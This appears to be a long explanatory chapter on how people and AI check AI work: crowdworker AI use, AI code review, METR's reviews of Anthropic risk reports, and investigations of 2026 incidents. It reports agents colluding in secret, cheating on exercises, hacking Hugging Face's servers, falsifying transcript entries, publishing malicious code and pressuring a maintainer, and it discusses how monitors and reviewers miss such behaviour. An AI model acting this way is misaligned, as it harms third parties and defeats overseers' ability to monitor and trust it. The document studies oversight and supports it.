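A human layer adds less if the human asks an AI for the answer. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of online crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting people for paid studies, said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

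Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who commission crowdwork. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This figure doesn't show what share of answers came from AI, and many researchers may have missed AI-generated answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed some. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Of the researchers who found such answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

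All these figures concern written answers. AI use is probably harder to detect in ratings, because a rating is usually a click and has no writing style to give it away. Planted questions may not help, since a rater who copies a model's verdicts could do well on them while repeating the model's mistakes on the rest. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks.

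A company can also have AI audit its human raters. An AI judge labels every item, and a senior reviewer rereads those on which the judge and the rater disagree. Suppose the labels in the batch with 80 errors in 1,000 are either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If the judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the rater, it disagrees with 72 of the wrong labels and 92 of the right ones. The reviewer could correct 72 errors by rereading these 164 labels, compared with 16 from a random sample of 200. However, if the rater had copied her labels from the same AI model, the judge would agree with all of them and the reviewer would have nothing to reread.

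More often, people audit AI labels. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot-testing system from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. An AI judge suggests a label and highlights its evidence. The reviewer still has to choose a label herself, because an "approve" button would make it too easy to go along with the AI. By default, people review 20% of the chatbot's answers, and their labels determine which of three AI judges may score the rest.

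To qualify, a judge must score above 0.5 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights every possible label equally. This is a low bar, since random guessing scores about 0.5 on evenly split yes-or-no labels. The measured agreement between judges and people may also be too high, because reviewers see an AI suggestion before they decide, much as the Greek teachers saw a proposed mark. Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local quality check, not proof that a judge is correct. In their pilot, people reviewed only about 40 answers across 12 test runs, and most users stayed with the default judge, so they saw few disagreements between judges.

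### AI review of code

On software teams, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. AI now writes changes faster than colleagues can read them.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers described more and larger changes, authors who took less responsibility for their code, and tired reviewers who skimmed or skipped reviews. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Half said reviewing had become less useful for learning new ways to code, which could eventually make them worse reviewers.

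Developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that AI review saves no time, since the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use it. Developers found AI review more helpful when the organisation gave reviewing proper resources and when authors checked their changes more before submitting them.

Organisations disagree about where the chain of review should end. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The Debian project, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, requires a person to review every change.

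OpenAI has an AI reviewer read every pull request inside the company, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. By October 2025 it was also reading more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The team deliberately let it miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

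P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer estimates a 30% chance that it has found a bug. The developer needs half an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another hour through distraction and lost trust. If the bug would take ten hours to repair later, the comment saves an expected 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 hours. If the repair would take only two hours, the comment loses an expected 0.6 hours, so the reviewer should not make it, even though it suspects a bug.

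### What a positive reaction measures

More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and developers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. Developers therefore found many of the comments useful, but these figures don't measure what share of the faults the reviewer caught, because they cover only the comments it made.

Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 serious faults. A cautious reviewer posts 50 comments, 45 of them about real faults. If developers judge every comment correctly, 90% of their reactions are positive, but the reviewer misses 55 faults. Another reviewer posts 180 comments, 90 of them about real faults. It misses only ten faults, but half of the reactions are negative.

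Developers also misjudge comments. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that the AI was right. She had also begun to see people treat the AI's approval as a sign that code was safe to release.

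The OpenAI team tested how many problems the reviewer could find among those people had already confirmed. It found a substantial share even with a small computing budget, but as the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test did not measure how well the reviewer finds problems that nobody had noticed.

This gap matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. To look for signs that the model was evading its own checks, the team compared how often review comments led to a change. They did so 46% of the time on AI-written pull requests and 53% of the time on human-written ones, and the team concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective. But if the model has the same blind spot when writing and reviewing, it posts no comment about the resulting faults, and neither percentage changes. Trębacz and colleagues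 also report more relevant evidence, that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure.

### Faults that escaped review

The clearest records of missed faults come from later fixes. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often name the earlier change that introduced it. Roman Gushchin used 1,000 recent fixes to test Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs. *The Sashiko patch-review system* quotes him as saying that human reviewers had missed all of them.

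That comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, because the test included only bugs they had missed. Bugs they caught never entered the kernel and so never needed a fix. The result shows that an AI reviewer can find many faults that people overlook, but the figure covers only bugs that someone eventually discovered, and no false-positive rate is given. Missed bugs were common long before AI wrote much code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in the changes being approved.

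Adding more kinds of checks does not always help. In March 2026, Anthropic released a change to its coding tool, Claude Code, that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning a single time, when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the tool kept deleting it at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. After users complained, engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

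Anthropic later gave its AI code reviewer all the relevant code and reran it on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. In response, Anthropic gave its reviewers more of the surrounding code. The rerun involved only one known bug, so it does not measure how many other bugs a reviewer with more code would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

Researchers have also studied whether AI-written changes lead to more bug fixes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But the author also added a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that these developers were busier. After allowing for this, the study found no significant excess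 of fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs and found that agents' accepted changes introduced bugs about as often as people's did, or less often. Both studies miss any bug that nobody has fixed yet. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) had no record of which faults the code contained, so it could describe AI reviewers' comments on AI-written code but not judge whether they were right. It suggests testing this by planting known bugs in realistic changes.

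Some faults escape even after a reviewer has described a problem. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the AI named a specific concern about how the code worked and passed the change anyway. In another 106, it raised no concern. The AI may sometimes have decided that the behaviour in question wasn't part of the task. A team that records only "pass" or "fail" loses the warning in those 163 reviews. Even a "fail" may achieve nothing if the review is only advisory, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing whether a rejection stops the change.

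## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims

An outside evaluator who doubts an AI company's safety claims usually can't block anything, whereas a failed code review can block a change. The evaluator can read the company's argument, ask for evidence and, if the contract allows it, publish an opinion. Since 2025 Anthropic has published risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, under terms that changed between reviews.

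### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 being misaligned and acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The conclusion relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The report also examined nine specific routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

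Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Like METR, they had access to evidence that the published version leaves out. They endorsed the report's risk estimate but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every objection from the two reviews, and thought more time and discussion would have settled some of them.

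METR began its official review in August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the stress-testing team's draft review, sample data from alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. The draft review let METR check the stress-testing team's work as well as the report itself, but it may also have steered METR towards problems the team had already found.

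METR agreed that the risk was low but raised three objections it considered significant. The first was that a model might be able to hide a bad goal without any reasoning. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the reward hacking it caught, and this could have taught the model to cheat when it saw a chance and never mention it, out of habit rather than as part of a plan. Second, METR thought the model could also have learned to recognise tests without explicit reasoning, which would make the alignment assessment weaker evidence than Anthropic believed. The third objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought that without any, even the models of 2025 might conceivably have succeeded.

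An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, compared with three and nine in the published version. Anthropic had fixed some problems before publication, and some of the issues in the published version were new. None of them changed METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable.

### What METR took on trust

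METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's judgement relied on. For example, it asked the company to confirm that nobody had trained the model in a way that quietly lowered its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and that METR was seeing the model's raw reasoning rather than a summary. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also approach other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had completed one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one employee in ten knew of a false answer and would say so, METR would have a 90% chance of missing it after interviewing one randomly chosen employee, and about a 21% chance after interviewing 15. Volunteers are not a random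 sample, so the real chances could be better or worse.

METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than for earlier models. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability. Anthropic removed them from the public report, and METR agreed that competitors might benefit from them.

One of METR's questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. A year later, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the security incident that its first search had missed. Both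 times, Anthropic's own staff found the error after the outside review gave them a reason to look.

### Verdicts on documents that were still changing

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The public version was dated February 11, 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revision that Anthropic shared privately on March 3. METR considered the risk low but was again concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

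METR (2026) published both reviews with an account of how they differed, so readers could see which criticisms had changed. The newer review assessed the March document, which outsiders could not read. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match that document in content, though not necessarily in wording.

In May METR was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a company that publishes a risk report is asking readers to rely on its argument. METR (2026) again issued an original and an updated review, because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

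### METR's own assessment of four companies

In all these reviews, METR criticised a case that Anthropic had written, but it built its own case for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about the models' capabilities and how staff used and monitored them.

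METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected that agents could plausibly make them substantially more robust over the following months.

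The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR still said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw without anyone announcing the withdrawal until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

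Letting companies withdraw silently can distort the results even if every sentence in the report is accurate. If five companies join and the one with the most worrying agents drops out, readers see a report on four companies and do not know that a fifth took part.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with them, but it stood by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

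### The August 2026 report, and Claude's review of it

Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed by how many of its own mistakes Anthropic had disclosed, provided that it had not silently left out the worst, which someone outside the company has to check.

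Anthropic also included a section of about two pages in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. A capable model can read a long report closely and may notice a contradiction or an unsupported step. If it points to a specific flaw, people can check whether the flaw is real even if they don't trust the model.

Claude's approval of a safety assessment is much weaker evidence than its criticism. An aligned model would approve a sound assessment, but a model hiding bad intentions would also have reason to approve it. Approval is therefore almost no evidence against hidden misalignment, which is one of the main things the assessment is meant to rule out. Anthropic could plant errors in copies of the report and count how many Claude finds, but this would measure Claude's skill as a reviewer, not its honesty.

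METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on October 20. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the supporting documents or staff interview METR had in 2025. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto all of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

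A company's veto over publication affects a review's value even if the company never uses the veto, because outsiders see only the reviews that the company has allowed. The company can suppress a damning review without arousing suspicion unless people know that the review is under way, in which case its failure to appear is a warning. A reviewer may also soften one criticism so that the rest gets published.

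METR had much more access when it reviewed the report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This review also revealed how the public report differed from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly called the boost AI gave its research significant but less than a doubling, while the private report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told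 readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with that number, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A company can influence a review without rewriting its conclusion. It can choose which documents the reviewer sees, limit the review to the company's own argument, pay the reviewer, or cut or block the reviewer's text. The table compares four of METR's engagements with the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026.

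| Engagement | What METR could see | Whose case METR assessed or built | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | The full report, the draft internal review, other documents, written answers and one staff interview | Anthropic's | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | METR's own | No approval right, but control over non-public information and a silent exit |
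| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anthropic's | Veto, and redaction of any part |
| Assessment of research speed, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | METR's own | Redaction of any non-public information, which METR could disclose |
| Terms announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | METR's own | No veto, and redaction only in set categories |

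Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially.

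A Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up its right to veto what METR publishes, but it can still demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

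#### Access for the reviewer, redactions for the reader

Giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to the assessment of research speed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

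METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore know that METR had to make a difficult judgement but cannot make that judgement themselves, so for them the checking stops at METR.

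Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than in the terms it had announced three weeks before publication. METR began the work in August, before that announcement.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September against relying on an evaluator's judgement in this way. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She therefore wants evaluators to investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could interpret the evidence themselves and see which evaluators were incompetent or too friendly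 to the company. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can meaningfully check Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners do not need the bank's permission to stay. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

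Friendship could have the same effect that Tirole attributed to secret favours between a worker and a supervisor, and it would not show up in the accounts. METR has publicly said that Anthropic failed to support one conclusion and may have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence against this worry. But METR kept its access in both cases, so it is unknown how it would act if a finding were likely to end that access.

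### Employees who talk to reviewers

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to speak openly. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and contact with METR became part of the dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

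OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with people at other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and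 they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

The public statements do not settle whether any of the three shared something improperly. But other employees now have reason to be cautious with an evaluator, even one their employer invited in, unless they have clear rules about what they may say. An interviewer who hears of no problems cannot easily tell whether there are none or people are afraid to mention them.

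### Inspection without an invitation

METR can enter a company only if the company agrees. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate their models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine, so it cannot quietly withdraw, as a company could from METR's pilot.

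These powers solve the problem of permission, but the Commission's experts still need a way to tell whether a model is aligned, and their behavioural tests have the same limits as METR's. The law also may not cover some of the riskiest work. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) cites lawyers who argue that a research exemption places the companies' internal testing of models outside the Act.

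## Incident investigations: what happened when reviewers could not read the evidence

Outsiders did get to examine a July 2026 incident that began in internal testing of this kind. OpenAI had given AI agents hacking exercises to solve in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Some also falsified entries in the transcripts of their own actions, which were the main evidence of what they had done.

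METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to find out how the agents had behaved and why. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with them under contract. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

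Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A two-million-token transcript contains about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Working 12 hours a day for six days, the three investigators could have read two such transcripts between them.

### Delegating the reading

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An analysis agent often managed a large tree of sub-agents, which read parts of the evidence and reported back to it. The investigators also ran 12 sweeps of the full set of transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. In each sweep, the model went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection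 of others, and wrote up its conclusions. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

The analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. The reports were often hard to follow, and many did not highlight the most important findings. For some sweeps, the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis. METR acknowledges that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents.

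The reviewers caught some errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up the differences it reported between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case, and its assessment was even less accurate. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

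GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. An internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied or slanted its analysis, and they worried that reading about agents that colluded might make it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident that they would have caught one.

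This doubt matters most where the analysts reported finding nothing. The sweeps turned up only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but a dishonest analyst that concealed strong examples could have written the same report as an honest one that found none.

METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. In later tests by Hall and Thompson, the best AI judges missed about a fifth of known sandbagging. Those judges looked for one kind of misconduct in separate transcripts, while METR's analysts had to reconstruct events involving hundreds of agents, so the tests don't settle how reliable METR's analysis was.

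### Checking the evidence another way

The investigators could use the message board to test whether any transcripts were missing. If they had a transcript for every agent that used the board, they should have been able to trace any message to its author.

At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They took 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. In a larger test, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

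OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had chosen these with a simple text search for use of the message board. The investigators drew a fresh sample of 100 messages, and the result was very different:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the probable author but not the action | 6 |
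| Found no author | 1 |

If the six probable matches are right, this sample gives 95% confidence that agents missing from the transcripts wrote less than about 5% of the messages. An analysis agent traced the messages, so the test was not fully independent of the model under suspicion. But for 93 of the messages, it had to name a particular action in a particular transcript, which a person can check far more easily than a summary of an agent's motives.

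The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They based the estimates on moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test favoured stretches with many known times, and even so the worst estimate was about nine hours out. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

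The fuller set of transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their transcripts. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. A new sweep and follow-up analysis found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total, but missed some cases that the investigators already knew about. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

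Other findings had much less support. An analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as seeking information about, or access to, the program that scored their exercises. The investigators had no time to inspect those labels carefully.

### The questions OpenAI left out

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions before the investigation began. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the exercises had contributed to the incident. It had, because an estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat.

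The agreed scope is open to criticism because it excluded the questions most relevant to preventing another attack. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR had published a list of topics that an investigation after such an incident could cover, and the scope left out three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

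OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. This cut-off weakened even the findings within scope. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from those days to check.

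OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

The investigators defended the access they had. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, shared unredacted transcripts and let them process up to ten times as much text per minute as before. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had found in the data. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called this an excellent precedent.

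METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Their defence is convincing on the completeness of the evidence, since they reported gaps and OpenAI filled most of them. But it does not address the criticism of the scope, because better data on the questions they investigated does not cover the ones they left out.

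### Searching for incidents nobody has noticed

OpenAI knew that an attack had taken place, but Anthropic had to find out whether its models had done anything similar without anyone noticing. Its first search missed one of four incidents. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. Even a careful check of the verdicts on the 141,000 transcripts the agents did find would not have uncovered it.

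Anthropic's much larger second search, which covered 481 million transcripts, found all four incidents again. That is some evidence that the search worked, but one that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise. For the second search, Anthropic had no separate record, like METR's message board, from which to draw cases and check whether the transcripts contained them.

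#### Taking a model's word for what it believed

Staff could misread an incident even after finding it. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The prompts had described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected Claude to the real internet. Its written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn its claim about what Claude believed and says it should not have relied only on Claude's statements.

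The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence from that run, out of context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said that the system was real in response to only about 1% of it. The model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

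In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed this incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR's analysts had made a similar mistake when they adopted the attackers' viewpoint. A checker that sees more of a model's reasoning is not always more accurate, because it may accept a bad justification along with the useful evidence. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour reliably.

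Anthropic also relied on language models to grade its experiments. Its staff could not check every grade by hand, so they trusted comparisons more than single percentages. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in two versions of an experiment, both measured rates of harmful answers will be too high, but the difference between them will be much less affected.

Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation of the four incidents on broader terms than OpenAI's. METR gets eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend, and transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

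### One incident, two assessments

Security staff at the UK AI Security Institute discovered a third case through a network traffic alert rather than a review of transcripts. On July 28, they noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

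The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the misconduct had begun on July 25. Its staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute accepted part of the blame because it had deliberately allowed internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran, and had written some prompts that wrongly led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

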